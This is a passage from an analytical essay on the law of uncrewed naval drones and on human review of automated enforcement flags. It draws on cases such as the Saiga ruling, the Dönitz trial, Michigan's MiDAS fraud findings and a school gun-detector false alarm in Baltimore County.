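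The convention defines a warship as a ship of a state's armed forces that carries its national markings, is under the command of a commissioned officer, and is "manned by a crew which is under regular armed forces discipline". *From technology to law* defends a strict reading, under which the crew must be on board. It accepts that a drone can be a ship, carry naval markings and have a commander on shore, but concludes that a fully uncrewed drone does not meet the crew requirement. The requirement goes back to the abolition of privateering in 1856, when governments wanted to separate ships acting for a state from private raiders. Petrig (2021), in *Unmanned offender and enforcer vessels and the multi-dimensional concept of ‘ship’*, lists the lawyers Simon McKenzie and Rob McLaughlin as leaning towards the same view. Schmitt and Goddard also think it unlikely that uncrewed craft qualify as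 warships.

The functional reading depends on the purpose of the crew. If the crew is there to ensure that disciplined members of the armed forces, answerable to their government, control the ship, they can do that remotely. Petrig attributes this view to Wolff Heintschel von Heinegg, who argues that an uncrewed craft could be a warship if its remote operators are under military discipline. The US Navy's legal handbook states outright that neither the commander nor the crew has to be on board, and the *Newport Manual*, a 2025 guide to the law of naval warfare, takes the same position.

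Nasu and Letts (2020), in *The Legal Characterization of Lethal Autonomous Maritime Systems*, take no side. They find that the plain words of the definition favour the strict reading. But the definition comes from a 1907 treaty on converting merchant ships into warships, and its drafters had no reason to think about ships without crews. Nasu and Letts expect state practice to settle the question.

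States have their own interests in how broadly "ship" is read, since a broad reading protects a country with many drones. In December 2016 China seized an underwater drone that a US Navy survey ship was using off the Philippines. The United States called the drone a "sovereign immune vessel" and got it back five days later.

The argument about warships matters less for peacetime policing than its prominence suggests because, as Klein points out, other government ships and aircraft may also carry out visits and hot pursuit if they are clearly marked and authorised for the task. The convention does not require these to have crews. So even under the strict definition of a warship, a marked coast guard drone could order a boat to stop and follow it until a crew arrives. Klein thinks this would be lawful, since the convention already lets an aircraft begin a chase and a ship finish it. She also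 thinks a drone could carry out the first stage of a visit, checking the ship's flag, by sending pictures of the ship's markings to people who then contact the flag state.

But this is an argument by analogy, and no international court has tested it. Soundings (2022), an Australian navy publication, treats the lack of explicit rules on drones in hot pursuit as a problem that needs reform.

In war, however, only warships may attack or capture enemy and neutral merchant ships. A British government lawyer gave similar advice during the 1982 Falklands war, in a memo cited in *Maritime Autonomous Vehicles* (2020). Read strictly, this rule would allow a drone to help enforce a blockade only as equipment of a crewed warship that controls it, and the drone could not capture a tanker in its own right.

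A drone controlled only by contractors fails the warship test on both readings, because contractors aren't under military discipline. Putting someone on board doesn't necessarily help it pass. Lawfare reports that two of the US Navy's "unmanned" ships, *Ranger* and *Mariner*, had civilian master mariners on the bridge, which leaves it unclear who was in command. In the Caribbean case, the drone's legal status probably made no difference, because a crewed ship made the stop.

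### If the stop was unlawful

A Just Security article on the seizure of the *Skipper* explains that the lawfulness of a peacetime stop depends on authority and jurisdiction. A court may have jurisdiction over a smuggler even if the craft that stopped him had no authority to do so. The outcome then depends heavily on which court hears the case.

Between countries, the usual remedy is money. The convention provides compensation for an unjustified pursuit, and for a boarding based on unfounded suspicion if the ship did nothing to justify it. Petrig notes that this compensation is owed to the "ship", which arguably means its flag state. In 1999 the Hamburg tribunal gave a full ruling on the *Saiga*, the tanker in the first prompt-release case, which Guinea claimed to have caught after a hot pursuit. The judges found that the Guinean patrol boats had given no signal the tanker could have seen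 or heard at the start, that they had interrupted the chase, and that the gunfire was excessive. Guinea had to pay about $2.1 million. A government whose drone began a chase would have to prove that the ship could have seen or heard a signal at the start, that the chase was uninterrupted, and that the drone had the authority to carry it out.

American courts once dismissed cases because a ship had been seized too far from shore. In 1930 the Coast Guard caught a British boat, the *Mazel Tov*, carrying liquor 11½ miles off Massachusetts. A treaty with Britain allowed such seizures only within an hour's sailing of the coast, and the boat could go no faster than 10 knots. In *Cook v. United States* (1933) the Supreme Court held that the government had no power to seize the boat and so couldn't pursue a case against it.

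Congress has since closed most of that route for drug smugglers. Under the current maritime drug law, only a foreign government can raise a breach of international law, so a defendant can't use one as a defence. Drones are most likely to help catch stateless speedboats, which have no government to object on their behalf, so courts are least likely to rule on whether the drone acted lawfully in those cases.

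In 2002, with Cambodia's permission, the French navy boarded the *Winner*, a Cambodian-flagged ship suspected of carrying drugs. In *Medvedyev v. France* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights held that the permission clearly covered the ship but not the detention of its crew, so France had violated their right to liberty. The court awarded each applicant €5,000. Similarly, a flag state's permission for a drone to inspect a ship's markings may not cover anything else.

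### What only a boarding party can bring back

Petrig observes in *Maritime Security in the Age of Autonomous Ships* that many of the rules on crime at sea assume that officers and suspects meet face to face and can hand over documents. Officials can get some of the same information remotely. From an office, they can check the name and number painted on a tanker's hull against a register. The *Skipper*'s claim to Guyanese registration would have failed such a check. But if the markings leave doubt, somebody has to inspect the papers, and a small smuggling boat may have neither papers nor markings.

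The boat may also have no working radio, and its crew may not understand the language used over a loudspeaker. Whether the boat counts as stateless can depend on how its master answers when a US officer asks for its nationality. A court would have to decide whether a question relayed through a drone counts as an officer asking. It would also have to decide whether silence meant refusal or a broken radio, which a boarding officer can usually tell in a minute.

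Cargo is even harder to identify from a distance. Nobody had established that the bales contained cocaine until the *Sampson*'s boarding team opened and tested them. Lewis calls seized drugs the key evidence for putting smugglers in prison. The search matters just as much to an innocent crew, because the quickest way to clear them is to let them show a boarding officer an ordinary hold, which a camera a mile away can't see into.

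An uncrewed craft also has nowhere to put survivors. If a drone had shot out the engines of the boat the *Sampson* stopped, with no ship nearby, two people would have been left on a sinking hull. Ships have a duty to help people in distress, and the US government holds that this duty still applies to uncrewed ships, according to Fletcher, Lesse and colleagues (2025), in *Uncrewed and Autonomous Systems*. It is unclear what the duty requires. Under a British industry code, operators should do their best to alert rescue services, while some states argue that an uncrewed ship can't assist. These positions mainly concern a drone that comes across an accident. A government that disables a boat has caused the danger itself, and calling a rescue service hours away is inadequate. It would be safer to forbid drones to fire at engines unless a crewed ship is close enough to pick people up.

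### What the drone's record can prove

A drone can record where a boat went, what its crew threw overboard, and which signals it received and when, all of which a human lookout remembers imperfectly. In a dispute over hot pursuit, these records could decide the case. If Guinea had sent a signal the *Saiga* could hear, a log of it might have helped Guinea's case. Klein notes that the published account of the Fire Scout seizure omits where the tracking began and where the frigate's team made the stop. The aircraft's log presumably includes both locations.

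The advantage is larger in long chases, which have strained crews and supplies, because a drone doesn't get tired. In 2003 Australia pursued the fishing ship *Viarsa 1* for 21 days through the Southern Ocean. But a long pursuit proves little about what a ship did before anyone saw it. A Perth jury acquitted the *Viarsa*'s crew in 2005, after prosecutors failed to convince jurors that the crew had fished illegally in Australian waters.

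Continuous tracking is also difficult for a drone as low as a Voyager. Suppose its sensors are 6 metres above the water, and a smugglers' boat that rises 1 metre passes directly by at 40 knots while the drone barely moves. The curve of the Earth hides the boat beyond about 7 nautical miles, so it stays in view for about 14 nautical miles, or 21 minutes. Following it for hours would take a chain of drones or help from an aircraft. At every handover, someone has to establish that the next sensor has found the same boat. With four near-identical boats in formation, like those the *Stone*'s crew found, one boat's history could easily be attached to another.

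A court should therefore get the original recordings, including any gaps, and not just a track plotted on a map. If the manufacturer operates the drone, it may be the first to hold those recordings, even though it uses successful seizures to sell the product.

Even a perfect record of a boat's movements can't show what was in its hold. It may be enough to justify boarding the boat, but it is a weak basis for confiscating it and a much weaker one for sinking it.

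### The submarine's problem

Navies have faced this problem before with submarines, which were badly suited to searching merchant ships and sending them to a prize court. A typical German submarine of the Second World War carried about 45 men, with none to spare for sailing captured ships and no room for prisoners. It was also fragile on the surface, where a merchant ship with one hidden gun could sink it.

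Early in the First World War, German submarines often surfaced, let a ship's crew take to the lifeboats, and then sank the ship. Britain armed merchant ships and sent out decoys with concealed guns, which made surfacing more dangerous. In February 1917 Germany began sinking ships on sight, including neutral ones, across large areas of sea.

After the war the naval powers kept submarines under the same law as surface ships. The London Protocol of 1936, which repeated a rule from a 1930 treaty, barred both from sinking a merchant ship before putting its passengers, crew and papers "in a place of safety", unless the ship persistently refused to stop or actively resisted a search. Lifeboats counted only if land or another ship was near enough to make the people in them safe in the prevailing weather. Germany joined the protocol within weeks.

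The rule broke down early in the Second World War. Germany moved quickly towards sinking ships without warning, and the United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

At Nuremberg, the Allies tried Karl Dönitz, who had commanded Germany's submarines and later its navy. The tribunal did not hold him guilty for attacks on British merchant ships, because Britain had armed them, often sent them in convoys, and told them to report submarines and ram them if possible. But it found that he had violated the protocol by ordering his crews to sink neutral ships without warning inside zones that Germany had declared, and by ordering them not to rescue survivors.

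Dönitz's lawyers argued that stopping to rescue people would have endangered the submarine. The tribunal accepted that this might be true, but held that a commander who can't rescue a merchant ship's crew can't sink the ship either, and must let it "pass harmless before his periscope". The rule stayed in force, but the tribunal did not base his ten-year sentence on these breaches, partly because Britain had ordered its own forces to sink all ships on sight in the Skagerrak, between Denmark and Norway, and Admiral Chester Nimitz had confirmed a similar American practice in the Pacific.

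The law lets a captor destroy a prize in narrow circumstances. Under the *San Remo Manual*, a non-binding restatement that experts published in the 1990s, a warship may destroy a captured enemy merchant ship only as an exceptional measure, when military circumstances prevent it from taking or sending the ship for a court ruling. The captor must first ensure that everyone on board is safe, and must save the ship's papers. Before destroying a neutral ship, the captor must also be satisfied that it can't divert or release the ship.

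The abandoned Declaration of London would have gone further. A captor that sank a neutral ship would have had to prove exceptional necessity before the court considered whether the capture was valid. If it failed, it would have had to pay compensation, however strong the grounds for capture. Such a rule gives a navy a reason to keep the ship afloat, because even strong suspicions would not excuse sinking it.

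### Where the comparison holds

Like a submarine, a drone can find a ship and may be able to destroy it, but it can't bring the ship, its crew or its papers to a judge. The pressure to destroy ships could also grow as it did with submarines, because drones are multiplying faster than boarding teams and the Coast Guard already detects far more suspect boats than it can pursue.

The dispute over whether a drone can be a warship doesn't create an exception to the protocol. On the functional reading, a drone can be a warship and so must obey the protocol's rule on crews and papers. On the strict reading, it isn't a warship and has no independent right to attack merchant ships. If it counts as a weapon, like a torpedo, the protocol still binds the commander who launches it.

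Dönitz's excuse is much weaker for a drone, though, because a drone has no crew aboard, whereas a submarine that surfaced to stop a ship risked 45 lives. A drone can come close, hail the ship repeatedly, remain there under fire and call for help by radio. If it or another drone can keep the ship in view until a crew arrives, there is no need to sink the ship to prevent its escape.

The exception for ships that refuse to stop is more worrying. A submarine captain could see a crew lowering its boats or waving a white sheet. A drone's software might classify a ship as refusing because it didn't slow down within two minutes, even if its engine controls had jammed or the crew hadn't understood the order. A person should at least look at the pictures and try a second way of communicating before anyone treats silence as refusal.

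The protocol is also a wartime rule, so the comparison doesn't justify treating smugglers as enemy shipping. Peacetime law allows less force. In the *Saiga* ruling, the tribunal described the normal practice as signalling the ship first, then taking measures such as firing across its bow, and using force against it only as a last resort, with every effort to avoid endangering life. If no boarding team can reach a suspected smuggling vessel in time, the peacetime equivalent of a submarine letting a ship pass is to keep following the vessel, warn the authorities at its likely destination, and accept that it may get away.

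## What reviewers are shown, and how often they catch a machine's mistakes

A reviewer who can't go to the scene has to rule on whatever the agency sends. A drone's recording at least shows where a boat went, but the reviewer of an automated flag may get only a score and a request for permission. Even a full file helps only if reviewers can still judge for themselves after seeing the machine's answer.

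### Records of the whole process

In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) argue that organisations should build automated systems so that others can review them, a property they call reviewability. They think much research on accountability is too narrow because it tries to explain how a model reached its output, when the mistake may lie in the system's purpose, the choice of data, or what an official did with the output.

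The idea comes from English administrative law, under which courts mostly ask whether a public official reached a decision properly, rather than whether the decision was right. For instance, the official must consider everything relevant, ignore everything irrelevant, and not hand the decision to somebody else. A judge could apply these tests to a number-plate system without understanding its code, by looking at what went into it and what officers did with the results.

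Cobbe and colleagues divide the life of a system into four stages and set out what to record at each:

- Commissioning: what the system is for, what risks the agency foresaw, and what it agreed with the supplier, including any right to inspect the product.
- Model building: where the data came from, how developers cleaned and labelled it, how they tested the model, and what they counted as success.
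- Decision-making: the inputs and outputs in each case, what appeared on the user's screen, what the user did, and what happened next.
- Investigation: any audits, what they found, and what the agency changed as a result.

Records of how a model was built can reveal a problem that no single case would. Developers often can't measure what they care about, so they use a stand-in. For example, the developer of a smuggling detector knows only whom officers caught, not who smuggled. A model trained on past arrests may therefore learn where officers used to look.

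Records of the decision-making stage must cover what actually happens, because daily practice tends to drift from the manual. If the manual requires agents to check every photograph of a number plate, but the log shows that an agent closed the file after two seconds, the reviewer should go by the log.

Recording everything would be a mistake because it would create a detailed store of people's movements that other agencies might want, and it could bury the useful facts. Cobbe and colleagues want records to be relevant, accurate, proportionate, and comprehensible to the person who will use them. The Utah judges took a median of three minutes per case, and a reviewer working that fast can't use a 300-page audit.

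The framework also needs an addition before it can be used for interdiction. An agency can follow every step properly and still stop an innocent driver, so a reviewer who can prevent the stop must also ask whether there is good reason to stop this particular vehicle.

### A case file on one page

Suppose an agency wants to stop a pickup truck and search its trailer. The table shows what it could send the reviewer. All the entries are invented.

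| Item | Entry | Created |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Stop and search a grey pickup and trailer heading south; ruling needed by 14:30 | Tuesday 14:06 |
| Raw sensor data | Five photographs of the plate, with the place and time of each; one is blurred | Sunday 07:12 to Tuesday 13:58 |
| Model version | Route model 4.2, in use since 1 March | 1 March |
| Score and threshold | 0.81; the model flags anything above 0.75 | Tuesday 13:59 |
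| Known error rate | Of the last 200 vehicles stopped with scores between 0.75 and 0.85, 164 carried nothing illegal | 31 March |
| Other grounds for suspicion | None | Tuesday 14:05 |
| Contrary evidence | The trailer belongs to a parcel firm that has made this trip every two weeks for a year | Tuesday 14:03 |
| Checks by staff | An agent compared the photographs with the plate number but did not phone the firm | Tuesday 14:01 to 14:05 |

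A reviewer with this page would probably refuse the search, or tell the agent to phone the firm first.

The photographs let the reviewer catch a misread plate in seconds. The score needs more care. In this example, only 36 of 200 similar vehicles (18%) were carrying contraband, but a reviewer could easily read the score of 0.81 as an 81% chance of smuggling.

The error rate must be the share of flagged vehicles that turned out to be innocent. An agency might prefer to quote the share of innocent vehicles it flags, which sounds much better. In the earlier example of 10,000 boats, that figure was 1%, while 91% of the flagged boats were innocent. Even the right figure covers only vehicles that officers stopped, and a search that finds nothing may have missed something.

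The version number links the page to the much longer records that Cobbe and colleagues describe. The agency could give the reviewer those records in advance, to study once for each version. If the developer then updates the model, the reviewer can see from the new number that the old tests may no longer apply.

Timestamps let reviewers separate the reasons for a stop from what officers discovered afterwards. Cash found at 15:00 can't justify a stop at 14:30. For this to work, the system must timestamp each entry automatically, and staff must be able to add entries but not replace them.

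Contrary evidence is the hardest item to fill in honestly, because the agency that wants the stop also writes the file. A blank could mean that staff found nothing or that nobody looked, so the file has to list the checks they made. The driver can't take part in the review without learning of the planned stop. It would be safer to have someone else look for innocent explanations.

### When the grounds stay hidden

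The invented truck resembles the one Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo was driving when an officer stopped him in Texas for going 5 miles an hour over the speed limit. No reviewer saw a page like this before that stop, and the procedure made it unlikely that one would see the grounds for it later. In an Associated Press investigation published in November 2025, Tau and Burke found that officers call such stops "whisper", "intel" or "wall" stops. "Wall" refers to walling off the federal tip from the reason on record.

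Joel Babb, the deputy who stopped Alek Schott, testified that he typically writes "subsequent to prior knowledge" in his reports. The phrase indicates a tip from another agency but gives few details about it. Another reason for a stop is easy to find, since according to Babb the Texas traffic code has "thousands of things you can stop a vehicle for".

Since 1996, the US Supreme Court has allowed a traffic stop if the officer had good grounds to believe the driver broke a traffic rule, whatever the officer's real motive.

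The federal agents had evidence suggesting that Schott was innocent. According to court records, they knew he had spent the night in a hotel about 80 miles from the border, met a colleague there in the morning and driven with her to a business meeting. A case file would have listed the meeting as contrary evidence. Instead, the information went through a group chat, which Babb later deleted from his phone. Schott's lawyers recovered some of the messages. Tau and Burke obtained more than 70 pages of the group's chats from the summer of 2025 and found that a participant had switched on disappearing messages.

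Secrecy also prevents outsiders from calculating the error rate, because they cannot count the flagged drivers who were carrying nothing if police reports leave out the flag. The public has only isolated claims to go on. The former agent claimed that 85% of his stops found contraband, which implies that 15% found nothing. After finding nothing in Schott's truck, Babb remarked that "nine times out of 10, this is what happens", though he was speaking loosely, and perhaps about his stops in general. A year of case files that recorded the flags would show which man's figure was closer.

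The Border Patrol's parent agency says that a strict policy framework and the Constitution govern its use of plate readers. It cites national security in declining to discuss operational details, and it argued in Texas that releasing records would help people avoid detection. That is a fair reason not to publish the cameras' locations, but a judge can read a file in private, so it is a poor reason to withhold from the judge the fact that a car was flagged. In one federal case in California, an agent openly told the court that he had singled out a Nissan Altima through "targeted analysis on vehicles exhibiting suspicious travel patterns".

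In January 2026, a federal judge upheld the network of license plate cameras in Norfolk, Virginia, though he accepted that such surveillance could "someday" go too far, according to Bloomberg Law's *Court Finds Norfolk's License Plate Cameras Are Constitutional* (2026). He was ruling on the collection of the data. A driver stopped for taking an unusual route has to learn that the route was the reason before arguing that it was a bad one.

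### Can people do the job?

Even with a complete file, the reviewer may simply agree with the machine. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents that rely on a person to check an algorithm's output. One, a Washington State law, allows some government uses of face recognition only if important decisions receive "meaningful human review". Green found that these policies rarely cite evidence that such checks work, and that most research suggests people can't do them reliably.

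Green also argues that a rule requiring a human check can make a bad algorithm look safe enough to adopt, and that when something goes wrong, the agency and the supplier can blame the junior official who was supposed to catch it. If so, a useless check can be worse than none, because without it the agency might not have dared to use the system.

Green would let an agency use an algorithm only after two stages. The agency would first have to explain in writing why it should use the algorithm at all, with evidence that the algorithm improves people's decisions and that the proposed oversight works. It would then publish this justification, and could start only after the plan had passed public review and won approval. The Border Patrol's plate-reader programme could hardly pass the second stage while its criteria stayed secret.

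Green's own example of human oversight is a judge deciding whether to follow a risk score. A judge may be free of the agency's pressures and still trust the score too much, so making the reviewer independent does not by itself answer Green's objection.

Defenders of human review can reply that many of the experiments tested the wrong people. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reviewed 13 studies, nine of which found automation bias. Five of those nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no expertise or stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. People who earn money by finishing many small tasks have little reason to check each one. All four studies that found no automation bias used experts on tasks that matched their own work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says the strength of the bias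 also seems to vary with the task, the screen design, and whether people must answer for their decisions. Trained staff also cancelled the false gun alert in Baltimore County.

A machine's mistakes can mislead even experienced reviewers. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on doctors' reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and the most experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The experimenters invented the suggestions, so the exact numbers may not hold in a hospital.

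These replies weaken the proposal less than they weaken Green's claim that people can't do the job. An agency with good reviewers should be able to prove its reviewers are good before the first stop.

### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan provides rare figures on both decisions that a computer made alone and decisions that people also handled. From October 2013 to August 2015, the state's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to identify benefit fraud and collect penalties. MiDAS followed "logic trees", which were fixed rules that the agency had written.

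The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC* describes how MiDAS worked. When an employer's wage report didn't match a person's claim, MiDAS sent the person a questionnaire. People had 10 days to answer online or 14 days on paper. If they missed the deadline, the system entered a finding of intentional fraud. It did the same if they chose certain multiple-choice answers, even if they denied any intent to mislead. The agency then demanded the money back, plus a penalty of two to four times the amount. Anyone who didn't appeal within 30 days or pay could lose tax refunds and then part of their wages.

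Patti Jo Cahoo received a demand for $34,475, including a $28,380 penalty. She had not answered a questionnaire in an online account she no longer checked, and she admitted deleting some of the agency's emails. A human examiner had opened her case, but under the rules her failure to answer still counted as fraud.

In 2017 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency finished rechecking 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. It reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 that the computer had passed to an investigator, according to the agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The better-known error rate of 93%, reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), comes from an earlier check of only some of the cases.

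The cases that reached investigators were probably stronger to begin with, so their lower error rate does not show that the investigators halved it. Suppose both groups of cases had begun with 850 innocent people in every 1,000. To bring the share of wrong findings down to 44%, the investigators would have had to clear 732 of the 850, or 86%, without clearing anyone who was guilty. This is hard to believe, because staff applied the same logic trees as the computer, including the rule that silence meant fraud.

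It is unclear which findings involved a person. In one case, an agency witness said an examiner had made the findings. But the status changes were logged as "batch", the label for automatic changes, and occurred within seconds of each other between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

The reversals also don't all mean the computer was wrong to flag a case. In most of them, the person had received too much money but had not intended to cheat. Others came from a bad rule, and an investigator who has to apply a rule can't catch a mistake in it. When the agency had no weekly wage record, it spread a person's pay evenly over three months, so someone who worked for one month and then lost the job appeared to be working while claiming benefits. The US Department of Labor later disallowed this method, which accounted for 72% of the reversals in an interim check of the cases that staff had handled, according to the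 Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

The agency's consultants had recommended that an examiner review the computer's decisions. But they also suggested that examiners should need a manager's approval to disagree with the computer, and that the agency should overcome its staff's reluctance to find fraud. An examiner in such a system can agree with one click but has to justify every disagreement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment with 2,784 participants, who corrected fewer of an AI system's errors when doing so took extra effort.

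The agency began refunding $20.8 million after its review. A separate lawsuit over seized wages and tax refunds ended in a $20 million settlement, which the State of Michigan (2022) announced seven years after the case began. A court approved the settlement for about 3,000 people in January 2024 (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). Michigan has also banned fraud findings based solely on discrepancies a computer identified. Green worries about this kind of rule because an examiner might satisfy it by mechanically applying the old logic tree.

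### Experiments on automation bias

In an experiment, researchers can give everyone the same cases and know which answers are right. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. The cadets were tested in 2025, and the public did the same task in 2022. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received a recommendation said to come from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. In the easier rounds, the public switched to a wrong AI recommendation in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%.

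Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right. In the trials where it was wrong, the rates were about 18% for the public and 8% for the cadets, after adjusting for differences such as age and sex.

The researchers suggest that military training and experience with AI may explain the gap, but they can't prove it. The cadets were also better at recognising the aircraft. In practice rounds without a time limit, they got 77% right, while the public got 52%, barely better than chance. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice, so this difference in skill may also have contributed to the gap. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill.

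Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. This figure probably overstates how much they distrusted the AI, because it appears to include people who had already chosen the right answer and had nothing to change.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested 28 pathology experts, most with more than 15 years' experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with help from a real AI model. For half of the images in each round, they worked against a 10-second countdown.

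The AI made their estimates more accurate on average. The average error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But a common DNA test needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so in practice what matters is whether the sample reaches that threshold. On this question, wrong advice turned 38 correct judgments into mistakes, about 7% of the 560 made with AI, while good advice corrected only 29 mistakes. A reviewer who must approve or reject a stop faces the same risk, that a tool improves the average estimate but causes more wrong decisions than it corrects.

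There were 19 of these harmful reversals with the countdown and 19 without it, but the average error in them was 28 points with the countdown, up from 19. With so few cases, that increase is only suggestive. The experts also gave the AI's estimate more weight when they were short of time, and this effect was statistically significant.

*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* measured how accurately people read X-ray images before and after seeing an AI system's opinion. Correct feedback raised accuracy by 13.4 percentage points. Wrong feedback lowered it by 4.8 points overall and by 9.6 among students. Whether the AI improved accuracy overall therefore depended on how often it was right. The loss from wrong feedback matters more for an agency whose flags are mostly false, as in the example of the 10,000 boats.

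These results measure how often people abandon a correct judgment, not c, the share of innocent targets that a reviewer would clear. The two differ because a reviewer who isn't swayed by the machine can still misjudge the case. An agency would have to measure c with its own reviewers and its own kind of case.

### What helps

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research finding that people over-rely on an AI's recommendation less when they are asked to decide before seeing it. The case file could first show the reviewer the photographs, the other grounds for suspicion and the contrary evidence, and ask for a provisional ruling. The score would appear only after the reviewer had recorded that ruling, and the log would keep both the provisional and final rulings.

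Reviewers who cannot see the score can still assume that the model flagged every vehicle in the queue. Mixing in some unflagged vehicles would make that assumption less reliable but add work.

Explanations of the AI's output are less dependable. They can increase over-reliance, and they reduce it mainly when checking the output is easy compared with doing the whole task alone. A reviewer can easily spot a misread plate from a photograph, but a paragraph about which features of the route raised the score may only make the flag more convincing. A plain warning may help more. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that such a warning reduced people's tendency to adopt the AI's bias when they classified tissue samples.

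The error rate in the file is useful only to a reviewer who knows how to use it. Kahn and colleagues described the adviser as extensively tested in some rounds and as still undergoing testing in others. The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was described as still undergoing testing. The public changed their answers at nearly the same rate in both cases, 11.7% and 11.4%.

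Reviewers may also grow less careful as the machine gets better, and a long run of correct flags leaves them poorly prepared for a wrong one. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

Test cases with known answers could counter this by making errors less rare. Airports use a similar method, with software that inserts images of fake weapons into X-ray scans of real bags. None of the experiments described here tested the method on people who review stops, so its effect on their accuracy is uncertain. But the test cases would measure c directly. If a reviewer catches 80 of 100 planted mistakes, the true rate is probably within about 8 percentage points of 80%. With only 20 test cases, the margin would be about 18 points. If a reviewer approved a test case, the system would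 have to cancel it automatically so that no crew was sent to stop a truck that didn't exist.

If reviewers get one test for every 20 real cases, a reviewer who rules on 10 real cases an hour would need 200 hours to reach 100 tests. The tests also lengthen the queue. By the earlier formula, they would raise the share of late rulings only from 37% to 39% at 10 alarms an hour, but at 19 alarms an hour nearly every ruling would be late.

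The evidence for giving each reviewer fewer cases is indirect, because no experiment described here varied the caseload. Rosbach and colleagues found that experts relied more on the AI under time pressure, but they created that pressure with a countdown. They point out that pressure in real laboratories usually comes from the number of cases.

Giving reviewers more time helps only if they use it. *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence in Quality Assessment* compared auditors' reviews of mental health records before and after their employer added AI recommendations. The auditors' average time per record fell from 8.8 minutes to 8.1, and they passed slightly more records. The comparison was not randomised, and some of the extra passes may have been correct. But an agency that halves its reviewers' caseload should still plant test cases to see whether they catch more mistakes or just finish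 early.

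## Making the reviewer's decision bind

A reviewer can read the whole file and correctly reject the machine's flag, but change nothing because someone else acts on the flag anyway. This happened at a Maryland school in October 2025, after a review that took about two minutes.

### Kenwood High School

Omnilert supplies Baltimore County's school gun detector. On the evening of 20 October, Taki Allen, a 16-year-old pupil, was waiting with three friends outside Kenwood High School after football practice, with a packet of crisps. Baltimore County Public Schools and The Banner give the same times for what followed, except for the dispatch at 7:21. That time comes from a lawsuit the four pupils filed in November 2026, as described in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*.

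- 7:04 p.m.: An alert goes out to 15 people, five from the school system and ten from the police.
- 7:05 to 7:06: The district's head of school safety, a school safety manager and a police sergeant who works with the schools review the alert and cancel it.
- 7:17: The school's principal reports the alert to the police officer assigned to the school. Because it is after hours, he calls the local precinct.
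- 7:21: The police dispatch officers.
- 7:23: The first officer arrives, expecting a suspicious person with a weapon.

Officers pointed guns at Allen, handcuffed him and found the crisp packet. The pupils say police handcuffed and searched all four, but CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system* reports that police detained all four and searched one.

The reviewers had enough time and reached the right decision. They needed two of the seventeen minutes between the alert and the dispatch. All three were insiders, so the case doesn't test independent review, but a judge who had cancelled the alert in the same way would have had no more effect.

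Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated why the cancellation failed. The principal had opened the alert as a text message on a phone, followed a link to the video, paused it and enlarged the image. Zooming in on the pupil's hand could make a user miss the cancellation message. The principal told investigators she had tried to contact the safety staff, and had noticed the cancellation only after the police told her they had cleared the grounds.

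The pupils give a different account. According to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*, they allege that the principal overrode the cancellation and sent the school's officer a screenshot of Allen, which wouldn't update when the alert was cancelled. No court has ruled on these claims. The reviewers either lacked the power to stop her, if she overrode them, or had no way to make sure their message reached her, if she missed it. A well-designed system would have to prevent both the override and the missed message.

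Even the district seemed unsure of its own rule. Its spokesperson first said the principal had followed protocol, then clarified that administrators are expected to work directly with the central security staff, according to The Banner's *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips*. The district says other staff receive alerts only "for awareness", but the alert included a picture of a supposed gunman, and the principal could set off an armed response with one message.

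A police sergeant had helped to cancel the alert, but the cancellation didn't reach the officers who drew their guns. According to WMAR-2 News, the inspector general found that the school system loses control over alert notifications once the police become involved.

The district has sent staff thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% required a call to the police. Copying every alert to principals and police before anyone has ruled on it therefore spreads many alarms that reviewers will soon cancel. The inspector general recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts, send alerts through Omnilert's app instead of by text message, and train staff and police twice a year. Omnilert told WMAR-2 News that "a canceled alert must stay canceled", but canceling an alert in its software had no effect on a police dispatcher.

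### El Paso and Fort Hancock

At El Paso in February 2026, Customs and Border Protection (CBP) officers fired a counter-drone laser before the reviewer, the aviation regulator (FAA), had reached a decision. The officers had borrowed the laser from the Pentagon, and the military had trained them to use it, according to CBS News' *Why is the U.S. government exploring using high-energy lasers*. The FAA was due to discuss its safety concerns with the Pentagon later that month, but the Pentagon let CBP go ahead, according to people familiar with the events cited in *Pentagon let CBP use anti-drone laser before FAA closed El Paso airspace* (Kim, Finley and colleagues, 2026).

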